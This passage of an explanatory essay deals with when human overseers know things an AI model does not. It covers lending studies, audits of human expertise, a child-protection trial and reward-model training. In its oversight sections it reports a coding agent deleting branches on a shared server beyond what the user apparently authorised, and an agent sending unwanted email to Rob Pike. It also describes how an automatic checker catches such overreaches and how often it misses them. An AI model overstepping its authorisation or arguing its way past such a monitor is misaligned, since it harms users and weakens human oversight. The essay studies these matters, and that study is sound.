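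All 24 officers came under the new policy at once, so there is no comparison group. At about the same time, the company separated the department that approved loans from the one that brought in applications, which may have reduced the pressure to approve. The data include fewer loans from the second half of the year, probably because more of those loans were still running when Chen and colleagues collected the data.

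### Profits on loans the AI never made

The AI's profits are hypothetical. In calculating them, Chen and colleagues assume that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the AI's. Liu objects most strongly to this assumption in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. An officer who doubles a loan may cause the default by giving the borrower more debt than the business can repay. In those cases the officer did the most harm, but the calculation also counts the default against the AI.

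The assumption is especially awkward for loans the AI recommended refusing. Chen and colleagues suppose that the company would have lent this money to somebody else at the average interest rate, but they still apply the original borrower's repayment record. If that borrower defaulted, they treat the hypothetical loan as a default too, even though the AI had advised against lending to that borrower.

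Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the 15,513 loans on which no payment was more than ten days late. Most of the results held, though the evidence on soft information weakened. This check removes the doubtful defaults, but also the loans on which an officer's generosity could have done the most damage.

Chen and colleagues also tried assuming that borrowers would have drawn the same amount under the AI's limit whenever the limit allowed it. This removes most of the credit officers get simply for lending more. Of the five soft-information measures, only explanations of lawsuits or cash flow and, weakly, personal recommendations were still related to profit. All three signs of a conflict of interest were still associated with worse results. The evidence that conflicts of interest do harm is therefore more robust than the evidence that soft information helps. Chen and colleagues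 consider this test unrealistic because borrowers with higher limits tend to borrow more.

The data also contain only approved loans, because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping information about rejected applicants. If an officer had learned that the fittings maker's brother wanted to sell his share and rejected her application for that reason, the data would not include it. She would appear only if the officer had heard something reassuring and approved the loan. Liu therefore thinks the results may overstate the link between soft information and profit. They may also understate the harm from conflicts of interest, and the results on judgment could be biased in either direction.

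Liu suggests that the company at least count how often officers refused applications the AI had approved. If they did so in under 5 percent of cases, there would be little to worry about, but a rate of 20 or 30 percent would call for much more caution.

Even with perfect data, these links would be correlations, because the company assigned applications to officers at random but family support wasn't randomly assigned to borrowers. The value of family support may also depend on how this lender collects its debts. When a borrower won't pay, its staff may pressure them through relatives and business associates. China also has no personal bankruptcy. The company usually recovers at least its principal, so generous lending costs it less than it would many other lenders.

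### A slider for half the lenders

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) report one in *Machine + Man*. It involved 428 suppliers that lend to other businesses through trade credit, which means selling them goods and letting them pay later. All of the suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 on the chance of paying on time and recommended a credit limit.

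Before the trial, suppliers who subscribed to Credit2B saw its recommended limit as a fixed number. Many had to include the Credit2B report in the paperwork for a loan, and some needed a senior manager's permission to depart from the limit. At the end of November 2018, Costello and colleagues gave a random half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower it. These suppliers learned from an email and an online training session that they should use the slider if they had private information about a customer. None of the 428 suppliers knew they were in an experiment.

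Suppliers in both groups already departed a good deal from the model, lending amounts that differed from the recommended limit by about 51 percent on average. The slider increased this gap by about 18 percentage points relative to the control group. The trial therefore compares more human discretion with less, not human discretion with a machine deciding alone.

Suppliers with the slider moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and shifted credit towards customers whom the model rated as riskier. These customers turned out to be better than their scores suggested. Over the next two months, late payment by customers fell 13 percent more for suppliers with the slider than for the rest. The average credit score of their customers, weighted by how much each one owed, rose 2.8 points more on a 100-point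 scale. Costello and colleagues took these scores from another company, Experian, because Credit2B's own scores might have risen just because of the extra credit.

Nearly all of the improvement came from private companies with no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. These customers made up only about a tenth of the observations on private companies, and their relative improvement in credit scores was 3.9 points. Suppliers with the slider did no better than the control group on listed companies or on private ones that used social media. Costello and colleagues conclude that models already used so much public information that many small private firms no longer needed a lender who knew them. The model dates from 2017, so the group that still needs such a lender may have shrunk.

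The suppliers' notes suggest what they knew. In the past year, they had commented on 18 percent of the customers whose credit departed most from the model, compared with 6 percent of the others. One note was about a rumour that a customer had lost its biggest client. Another was about an owner whose daughters had been running the company for years. The fittings maker's loan officer knows this kind of thing about her.

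Among customers with many suppliers competing for their business, the group with the slider had more late payment than the control group. But total sales orders also rose much more for suppliers with the slider, although the estimated increase of 68 percent was so imprecise that the true figure could be close to zero. Some of these suppliers may have knowingly accepted slower payment to win business. The model did not account for this tradeoff because it predicted only whether a customer would pay on time.

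The trial lasted only a few months, too short to show whether the favoured customers eventually defaulted. Costello and colleagues did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, which makes chance findings more likely. To guard against this, they had an algorithm search for the groups where the slider changed lending most, and it also picked out private companies with little or no social media presence.

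### Showing officers the machine's reasons

An officer can also correct a model without having extra information about the borrower. *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment on loan evaluation, tested whether it helps to show people why the algorithm made its recommendation. Tian Lu, who worked on the study, explained the results in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The university says the officers were encouraged to question the AI, but according to Lu, the experiment varied only whether they could see the main factors behind each recommendation.

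The algorithm was very accurate, so officers were usually right to follow it. Officers who saw its reasons didn't disagree with it much more often than officers who didn't, but they chose better moments to do so. They tended to overrule it when its reasons seemed to contradict one another or didn't fit the case. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusing a shopkeeper while listing steady income and low debt among its main factors. An officer could see that something may be wrong without having met the shopkeeper.

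According to Lu, these corrections led the lender to turn away fewer good borrowers, without significantly increasing the number of approved loans that went bad. Officers and algorithm together did better than either alone, which is called complementarity. Neither of the other studies could show this, because they had no group of people deciding without a model. Lu also found that decisions got worse when officers disagreed with the algorithm too often.

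Loan officers who overrule a model too often add more mistakes than they correct. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 applications. An officer who overrules it on five and is right about three of them corrects three mistakes and adds two, so 91 decisions are now right. An officer who overrules it on 25 and is right about eight corrects eight mistakes and adds 17, so 81 are right. Even an officer who caught all ten of the model's mistakes would reduce accuracy by overruling it on more than 20 applications.

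### When overruling the machine paid off

Discretion helped most where the model had little data. The suppliers did better than the model's recommendations on companies with little public information, and the Chinese officers did better when they had learned something from the borrower. Where the model had plenty of data, human discretion made no difference or made the results worse. The Chinese officers did worst on borrowers with several loans, whose debts were already in the AI's data.

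Officers also did better when they had no other reason to say yes. Home ties and approval targets were associated with lower profits in China, and competition for customers was associated with later payment in the slider trial. A lender would want to prevent favours to people from an officer's home province, but a supplier might gladly wait longer for payment in exchange for a large order. Before treating an override as a mistake, a lender needs to know whether the officer was pursuing a goal that the model leaves out.

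In all three studies, people helped mainly by finding good borrowers whom the model had undervalued. In the subprime mortgage market, by contrast, lenders' soft information was valuable mostly for identifying bad borrowers. The Chinese study has no data on refusals, so it could hardly have found anything else. But the suppliers could cut credit as easily as raise it, and their increases were still much larger than their cuts.

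The studies differ on how often people should overrule a model. Lu's officers did well by disagreeing rarely, while the Chinese officers approved thousands of loans against the AI's advice and roughly broke even. The Chinese AI may have been much too cautious for a lender that nearly always recovers its principal. Or the officers may have done worse than they appear to have, because the calculation also assigned their defaults to the AI. The company could find out by following the AI's advice on a small random share of applications, including some of its refusals, and comparing the profits on everything it lent.

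The two studies also differ on whether officers should look at information the machine has already used. In China, officers who asked for documents that the AI had processed did worse, whereas officers in Lu's experiment benefited from seeing which factors the algorithm had relied on. Both results could hold if people are bad at redoing the model's calculation but good at noticing when the factors it relied on make no sense. The Chinese result is weaker because it faded once Chen and colleagues accounted for the other measures.

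It is also unclear how much a long relationship adds. The Chinese officers had half an hour with each applicant. The suppliers are a closer match for the fittings maker's loan officer, since they had dealt with their customers for about ten years on average. Yet the slider changed their lending to newer customers more than to older ones, and it reduced late payment by a similar amount in both groups. Suppliers told Costello and colleagues that they investigate new customers thoroughly, when the model has data on few of their payments. By the ninth year, a customer's payment record may already reflect much of what the supplier knows.

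## Which oversight judgments depend on information only people hold

A loan officer can know a customer for nine years and still know nothing that the customer's payment record doesn't show. People who oversee AI systems can be in the same position, with long experience and firm opinions but no information that the system lacks. A judgment depends on human-only information if it meets three conditions:

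1. The person observes something that no step of the pipeline takes in.
2. That observation bears on whether the decision is right.
3. The person uses it well enough to improve the decision.

Lending provides an example of each failure. The car loan underwriters saw little that wasn't also in the machine's file. Online lenders who gave good-looking borrowers cheaper loans were using information that no credit score contains, but looks had no bearing on repayment. The Chinese loan officers may well have known more about borrowers from their own province, yet they did worse with them.

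### Five kinds of oversight judgment

People leave a lot unsaid when they instruct AI agents, so overseers often have to judge what an instruction authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's log for Claude Code, its programming agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The user knows which they meant, but the agent's records don't settle it. A user who explains their own instruction largely settles what it authorised, whereas a loan officer can only predict what a borrower will do.

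Anthropic built an automatic checker for such cases, a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and blocks commands that look dangerous or unauthorised. An early version let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

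Another judgment is who an action will affect and how they would take it. On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent emailed Rob Pike, a creator of the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. The agent belonged to AI Village, a public project in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals, and according to Gizmodo the goal that day was to do "random acts of kindness". Willison (2025) reported in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* that Pike was furious. A person approving the email might have foreseen this, but so might a model that considered how strangers feel about unsolicited email from a machine. Only Pike really knew how he would react. An overseer has an advantage over the model here only if they know the people concerned, as a manager may know that a colleague is grieving and would take a cheerful automated message badly.

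Overseers also judge whether a situation is normal for their workplace. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but notices that a script mishandles an unusual case in the month-end close. Suppose the script marks forty invoices from one supplier as errors because they arrived late. The accountant knows that this supplier always bills late, under an arrangement made by phone. A model can't learn this from general accounting rules, though it might from several years of the supplier's invoices.

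Anthropic had a model rate how well users understood their task in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Sessions with novices reached "verified success" 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users of intermediate skill or better. Verified success required both hard evidence, such as code that passed its tests, and a model's assessment that the user had got what they wanted. The gap doesn't measure private information, because expert users also give clearer instructions, and much of what they know is also available to the model.

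Only some of what people know about whether a source can be trusted gets recorded. By default, Anthropic's checker trusts only the code repository in which the user is working and blocks the agent from running code copied from outside. An engineer may know that an outside repository belongs to a contractor her company hired last month, and she can add this to the settings so that the checker can use it too. She may also know that the contractor gets careless before a deadline, but nobody is likely to put that in a settings file.

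Judgments about whether code or a proof is correct usually fail the first condition. If a script that should add up a list of invoices skips the last one, the script contains everything needed to find the mistake. Similarly, whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones doesn't depend on who reads it, and programs such as Lean can verify every step of a proof in a suitable format. Finding an error in either takes skill, which a model can also have. In Anthropic's sessions that changed code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent, so knowing how to program seems to have added fairly little.

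There are exceptions, because a program can follow its instructions exactly and still be wrong for the purpose. The accountant's script might correctly apply a discount that the company stopped offering last week. A valid proof might establish a slightly different theorem from the one its reader needs. Both cases depend on what somebody wanted, so they belong to the first kind of judgment.

### Having information and failing to use it

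The third condition matters because an overseer who knows something useful may not think of it at the right moment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused 13.6 percent of these requests, while the automatic checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the checker missed. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

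Anthropic sells the product and had an interest in the result, but the gap is too large for that interest to explain. The result is good evidence about attention but poor evidence about private information, because the testers worked on a project that the researchers had set up. None of them could have remembered that a colleague had moved a customer's data into the "test" database. An engineer working on her own company's systems could remember it, but that won't help if she approves requests by reflex.

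People may use what they know more often when they are asked about the kind of decision they usually make themselves. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent shows them but 3 percent of its requests for permission. Plans may contain more to object to, but the difference also fits how users divide the work with the agent. In a typical session, the user makes about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it.

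### How to test for information the model lacks

An obvious way to find out whether people know something a model doesn't is to compare their accuracy, but this can give the wrong answer. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, explain why with a simple case. Suppose an outcome depends on two things, x and u, plus chance:

outcome = x + u + chance

A person who sees both x and u, but notices only whether each is positive or negative and judges somewhat erratically, can easily be less accurate than a model that uses x precisely but has no access to u. That person still has information about u that no model could get from x.

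Their audit looks for this information directly. It needs three things for each past case, namely the inputs that the model had, the person's prediction and what actually happened. The auditor then takes these steps:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible. No model that uses only those inputs can tell the two cases in a pair apart.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the person's two predictions, so that each case gets the prediction meant for the other.
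3. Work out how accurate the predictions are after the swaps.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000, and count how often the shuffled predictions do as well as the real ones.

If the person relied only on the model's inputs, shuffling their predictions between cases with identical inputs should raise accuracy about as often as it lowers it. If shuffling nearly always lowers accuracy, the person must have used other information to tell the cases apart. Unlike Liu's measure of soft information in the Chinese lending study, the audit doesn't require a model of how the person thinks.

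Suppose the software company audits 40 of its engineer's decisions on requests from an AI agent. The company runs all 40 requests on a copy of its systems to learn what each would have done, including those she refused. It sorts them into 20 pairs that look identical to the automatic checker. In 12 pairs, both requests were harmless and she gave both the same verdict, so swapping the verdicts changes nothing. In each of the other eight, one request was harmful and she refused only one. She refused the harmful request in seven of these pairs and the harmless one in the eighth.

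Swapping her verdicts in any of the seven pairs turns two right decisions into two wrong ones, and in the eighth it does the reverse. If she knew no more than the checker, each of the eight pairs would be a coin toss, and her chance of getting at least seven right would be

(8 + 1) / 2⁸ = 9/256 = 3.5 percent

Alur and colleagues count a tie between real and shuffled predictions as half, which gives 5/256, or about 2 percent. Either way, she probably had information that the checker didn't.

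This holds even if she is a poor judge overall. Suppose she also refused 20 of the 24 harmless requests in the first 12 pairs. She would then be right about only 18 of the 40 requests, while a company that approved everything would be right about 32. She would do worse because she refuses far too many requests, even though she knows which database is dangerous.

### Emergency-room doctors and a nine-item score

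Alur and colleagues found something similar when they applied the audit to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Emergency-room doctors decided whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has liver disease. Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital within that time. The table compares the doctors' decisions with simple rules based on the score.

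| Who is admitted | Share of all patients admitted | Share of patients with a bad outcome admitted | Share of other patients sent home | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The score looks better than the doctors, since a cutoff of 1 or 2 would have sent more people home and missed very few serious cases. But the doctors still knew something the score left out. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair made them less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in two. Shuffled decisions were as accurate as the real ones less than once in a thousand tries.

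In the other 956 pairs, swapping made no difference, often because the doctors had admitted both patients. The evidence therefore comes from 44 pairs, although they split very unevenly, 42 to two. The result holds however much worse it is to send a sick patient home than to admit a healthy one, because each of these 44 swaps either corrects both kinds of mistake or creates both.

### What the audit cannot show

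The audit detects information missing from the model's inputs, and some of that information may be easy to add. For example, blood thinners can make bleeding worse, but the score doesn't include whether the patient takes them. A doctor, or a nurse with a form, can find out by asking. If a hospital added the question to the score, the doctors' advantage might shrink or disappear, and the audit would have to start again with ten inputs.

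Each added input also makes identical cases harder to find. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of the same patients into 669 groups with identical inputs, most with only a handful of people. That is enough to show that doctors add something on average, but not which patients they help. Grouping patients by their total score gives much larger groups, and the doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes at most scores. But this shows only that doctors add something to that score, and a better model using the same nine facts might do as well as the doctors. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use an approach between these two, treating cases as alike if no model of a chosen type can tell them apart.

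The difficulty is severe for AI oversight because an agent's request comes with pages of text and no two requests are identical. A company could have a capable model estimate the risk of each request, then pair requests that have the same estimate. A positive result would then mean that the engineer knows something this model didn't infer. She might have learned it from a colleague or read the text more carefully.

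A negative result is harder to interpret. The person may have no extra information, may have information that doesn't matter, or may fail to use information that does, and the audit doesn't show which. There may also be too few disagreements to learn from. For example, if an engineer approves every request, the auditor has nothing to swap, no matter what the engineer knows.

Alur and colleagues also set aside cases where a prediction changes the outcome. At the hospitals, this problem was limited because a specialist, not the emergency-room doctor, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment, and the data included patients who came back after being sent home. But when an engineer refuses to let an agent delete a database, nobody finds out what the deletion would have done. Running requests on a copy of the company's systems can show what some actions would do, but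 not how customers would respond to an email.

Finally, the audit doesn't show who should decide. The doctors passed it even though they made more mistakes than the score did. Their result is a reason to look for a way to use what they know, but it doesn't justify letting them overrule the score whenever they like.

### A child-protection agency that withheld information from its algorithm

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, report a randomised trial in which people had information that an algorithm lacked, partly by their agency's choice. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large Colorado county. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed new reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. They usually had only minutes for each report and chose to investigate about 30 percent.

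The algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would take the child into foster care within two years. It drew mostly on the family's past contact with child-protection services and had no information about the new allegation. Workers could look up nearly all of the same history, and they also had the hotline's account of the call. The algorithm lacked that account partly because the text of new calls never reached the state servers on which it ran. But Grimon and Mills also describe the narrow inputs as the agency's deliberate choice, which reminded workers that their own diligence and expertise still mattered.

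The trial covered 4,681 children. The team could see the children's scores for only about half of the households, chosen at random. Workers were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where they had it.

Children whose scores were available went on to have 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.068), so it falls just short of the usual 5 percent standard. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

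The teams achieved this without investigating more families, or more of those with high scores. They seem to have chosen better on other grounds, because the children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than the children the control group decided not to investigate. In their notes, the teams also mentioned siblings and custody about 7 percent more often, and used words about timing, such as "new" and "prior", 6.5 percent more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more time to consider what had changed.

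Apart from the score, the teams had the same kinds of information about both groups of families, including the current call, which clearly mattered to the decision. A child with no history would get a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. So the first two conditions held with or without the score, and the improvement came from the third. A model that adds almost no new information can apparently help people make better use of information only they have.

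Grimon and Mills go further and suggest that people may work well with an algorithm only if some information is kept from it. The trial can't confirm this, because no team used an algorithm that had information from the call. The trial also had no group of families for whom an algorithm decided alone, which the law would not have allowed. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. On assumptions that favour the algorithm, its estimated results were slightly worse than those of workers who had the score, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

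The workers' advantage was also specific to that pipeline. A current language model could read the hotline's account if the agency let it. The workers' only extra information would then be what nobody had typed, such as a worker's memory of an earlier visit to the family. The agency could preserve the workers' advantage by withholding the account from the model, but it would need evidence that this protects children better than giving the model the full account.

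### Where the comparison with lending breaks down

A bank eventually learns whether each borrower repaid, so it can check thousands of its officers' approvals against a clear result, though it doesn't learn what rejected applicants would have done. Many harms from AI go unnoticed or are never traced to an overseer's decision. Anthropic acknowledges in its study of expertise that it can't tell whether anyone used the code from a session or threw it away. Missing outcomes are a problem for more than the swapping audit. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that any measure of complementarity needs known outcomes, so it can describe past decisions but can't show an overseer whom to trust on the next one.

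Serious harms are also rarer than defaults. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a company that audited 10,000 pairs of requests would find only about 20 pairs containing a harmful request, and could learn from only those. Anthropic's collection of real overreaches was similarly small, with just 52 cases, because someone had to catch the agent doing something dangerous in a real session.

The child-protection trial shows how much a study's conclusion can depend on choosing a good outcome to measure. The number of new reports to the agency about the same children barely changed, so a researcher who looked only at the agency's records might have concluded that the score had no effect. Grimon and Mills found the effect in hospital records, which the agency didn't control. An AI company that judges its overseers by user complaints could make the same mistake.

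Another difference is that the AI may know more than its overseer. A loan officer can read the whole credit file and add to it. In a typical Claude Code session, each user message sets off about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, and the user may read little of it. In some ways, this makes the agent more like a borrower, who knows the state of the business and wants the loan approved, than like a scoring model. Anthropic's checker ignores the agent's explanations of its own actions so that the agent can't persuade it to approve them. As a result, the checker sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up. No theory of soft information in lending covers a scoring model that might also be arguing for approval.

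The last difference favours the machines, because a language model can read a loan officer's notes and ask questions, which a traditional credit score can't do. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 32 percent of people's interruptions of Claude Code were to supply missing technical context or correct it. When the agent stopped on its own, 13 percent of the time it did so to clarify a vague request. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not be asking at the right moments.

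A model could therefore learn much of what only people now know by talking to them. Before deleting the "test" database, an agent could ask the engineer whether anyone had put live data in it, and she would remember that her colleague had. If it asked only for permission to delete a test database, she might say yes without thinking. The agent has to suspect a problem before it can think to ask about live data, and a loan officer has the same difficulty with a new borrower. But an agent can ask everyone who uses the database a long list of questions, which no loan officer would have time to do for a $250,000 loan.

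## Where AI training and monitoring discard what overseers know

An overseer's knowledge can improve an AI system only if it survives the pipeline. Suppose the software company trains an assistant on its own engineers' judgments. Staff in two offices send the assistant the same request, "Empty the orders database", and it drafts three answers:

- A empties the database at once.
- B makes a backup, which takes an hour, and then empties the database.
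- C does nothing except tell the user to ask an administrator.

In the larger office, the database is a practice copy that nobody needs, so engineers there rank the options A, B, C. In the smaller office, a database with the same name holds a customer's live data, so engineers there rank them B, C, A. One engineer in the smaller office picks B over A because she knows about the customer. The pipeline keeps her choice but can easily lose the reason for it.

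### A request without its setting

The request doesn't mention a customer. The engineer can supply that detail from memory, but an outside contractor would have to guess.

Many requests to language models leave out context needed for a good answer. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, sampled 3,580 requests from five collections used to compare language models. Three AI models agreed that 1,881 of them needed more context. A good answer to "Is coffee good for you?", for example, depends on whether the person has high blood pressure.

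Malaviya and colleagues then gave raters an invented setting for each request, written as follow-up questions and answers. Raters agreed with one another 3 to 9 percentage points more often, although only the largest increase was statistically clear. They also gave fewer reasons about style and more about content. Without a setting, raters preferred Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to OpenAI's GPT-4o by 49 percent to 40, counting ties separately. When both the raters and the models had the setting, so the models could write different answers, raters preferred GPT-4o by 53 percent to 33. When only the raters had it, their preference hardly changed.

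*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much outsiders miss. It used choices that programmers had made between two AI suggestions, in some cases while working on their own code. Other people then judged 30 pairs each of code completions, chat answers and edits. Their majority verdict matched the programmer's choice for 83 percent of completions, 70 percent of chat answers and 67 percent of edits, where guessing would give 50. The mismatches include differences of taste and plain mistakes, so the mismatch rates are upper limits on how much disagreement in these samples could be due to the judges not knowing the programmer's situation.

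### A choice without its reason

The training data records an engineer's judgment as "B preferred to A". A colleague who picked B because it sounded friendlier would leave the same record.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual ratings behind two preference datasets. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in the other, even excluding cases where nobody felt strongly. From reading a sample of these pairs, Zhang and colleagues inferred that answer length played a part in about 40 percent of them and an unclear task in about 20 percent. In one unclear task, a user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program). In one answer the model described itself as a server, and in the other it started behaving like one.

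These figures show that people's choices don't reveal the many different reasons behind them. No one seems to have measured in 2025 or 2026 how much private knowledge, as opposed to taste, is lost when only the choice is recorded.

Developers commonly turn the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater picking A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

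P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen. An answer that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73 percent chance, and one that scores 2 higher has an 88 percent chance. The developer adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Each answer gets one score, no matter who was choosing or what they knew.

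### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. It includes who the rater is, which instructions they had and any information available to them but not to the model. In the example, the hidden context is the office where the engineer works.

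They prove that when context is hidden, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats each of the others. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and an answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins. The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair equally often.

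Suppose 60 percent of the raters come from the larger office and 40 percent from the smaller one. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (empty at once) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B (back up first) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C (ask an administrator) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The reward model scores B highest, although 60 percent of the raters prefer A to both B and C. With A's score set at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. These scores imply that raters pick B over A 58 percent of the time, but only 40 percent did. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the same vote with five people and three colours.

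Including C changes the result even though nobody ranks it first. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40 and the model would learn A.

The formula doesn't account for the fact that losing a customer's data is more serious than wasting an hour, which arguably makes B the better single answer. If 80 percent of raters came from the larger office, A would have 1.6 wins and B 1.2, so the model would learn A and the assistant would delete live data in the smaller office. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't always reveal which answer has the highest average value, because a comparison records which answer is better but not by how much.

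The company can fix this by recording the setting. If it adds a field showing whether the database holds live data, and both the reward model and the assistant can read that field, the reward model can score answers separately for each setting.

| Answer | Wins, practice copy | Wins, live data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The assistant now learns A for the practice copy and B for the live data, and every engineer gets their first choice. When the setting was hidden, only 40 percent did. The fix depends on someone filling in the field correctly, both during training and when the assistant is in use.

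Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a real case of hidden context. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some raters had picked the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on the pooled choices has no information about which instructions each rater had. The researchers measured how often such models scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

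| Choices used for training | Harmful answer preferred | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

An extra column in the data would have preserved the missing fact, but a developer can also detect hidden context without knowing what it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the text explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent for the pooled data. In another version, judging each answer by the low end of its range reduced the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4 percent, with only a small loss of agreement about helpfulness.

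Averaging is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average value if the hidden factor is random and affects every answer in the same way, as a rater's passing mood might. The engineers' knowledge is different because it consistently leads them to favour particular answers.

### What averaging hides

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models give two answers scores almost as far apart when raters disagree about which is better as when they agree. In one model, which predicted ratings on a five-point scale, the gap averaged 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 when they strongly disagreed. Someone who saw only the scores could hardly tell whether the raters had agreed.

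A developer may not notice the loss in overall results either. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared experts with crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. The two groups often judged the same pairs of answers differently, yet they ranked six AI models identically. But the same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models 86 percent of the time.

These studies measure disagreement rather than knowledge. No public study seems to have measured how much private knowledge is lost to averaging in a reward model now in use. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that majority labels for hate speech hid minority judgments, but its extension of this finding to reward models is a hypothesis still to be tested.

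### Written rules and AI judges

The company could replace the engineers' comparisons of answers with an AI judge that applies a rubric, a list of criteria such as "completes the task without needless steps". As with a credit score, anything missing from the list would not affect the result. An answer that backed up the customer's data could even lose a point if the judge considered the backup a needless step.

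AI judges apply written criteria about as well as people do. *PRBench* (2025) measured agreement using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The better AI judges scored about 0.60 with professional experts, who scored 0.59 with each other. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests assistants that operate a phone for their user, an AI judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7 percent of the criteria. If the engineer's knowledge is written into the rubric, an AI judge can probably use it.

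AI judges do worse when the criteria are unwritten. Mittal and colleagues tested 13 of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, against the programmers' own choices. Even excluding pairs where a judge's verdict depended on the order of the answers, the best judge matched the programmers on 68 percent of completions, 67 percent of chat answers and 56 percent of edits. One possible reason is that programmers considered their team's conventions, which the code on the screen didn't show. Newer models may do better, but they still can't find a convention in text that doesn't contain it.

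For chat, an outside rater may add little beyond what an AI judge provides. Other people matched the programmers on 70 percent of chat answers, only slightly more than the best AI judge did. People did much better on completions, at 83 percent, but that figure comes from only 30 examples.

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) tested a research assistant that adapts its reports to the user's academic papers. It scored well with AI judges and invented users. But 21 real users found nine kinds of error that the judges had missed, such as a profile that overstated what the user knew. AI judges' predictions of these users' ratings never did better than guessing the most common rating every time.

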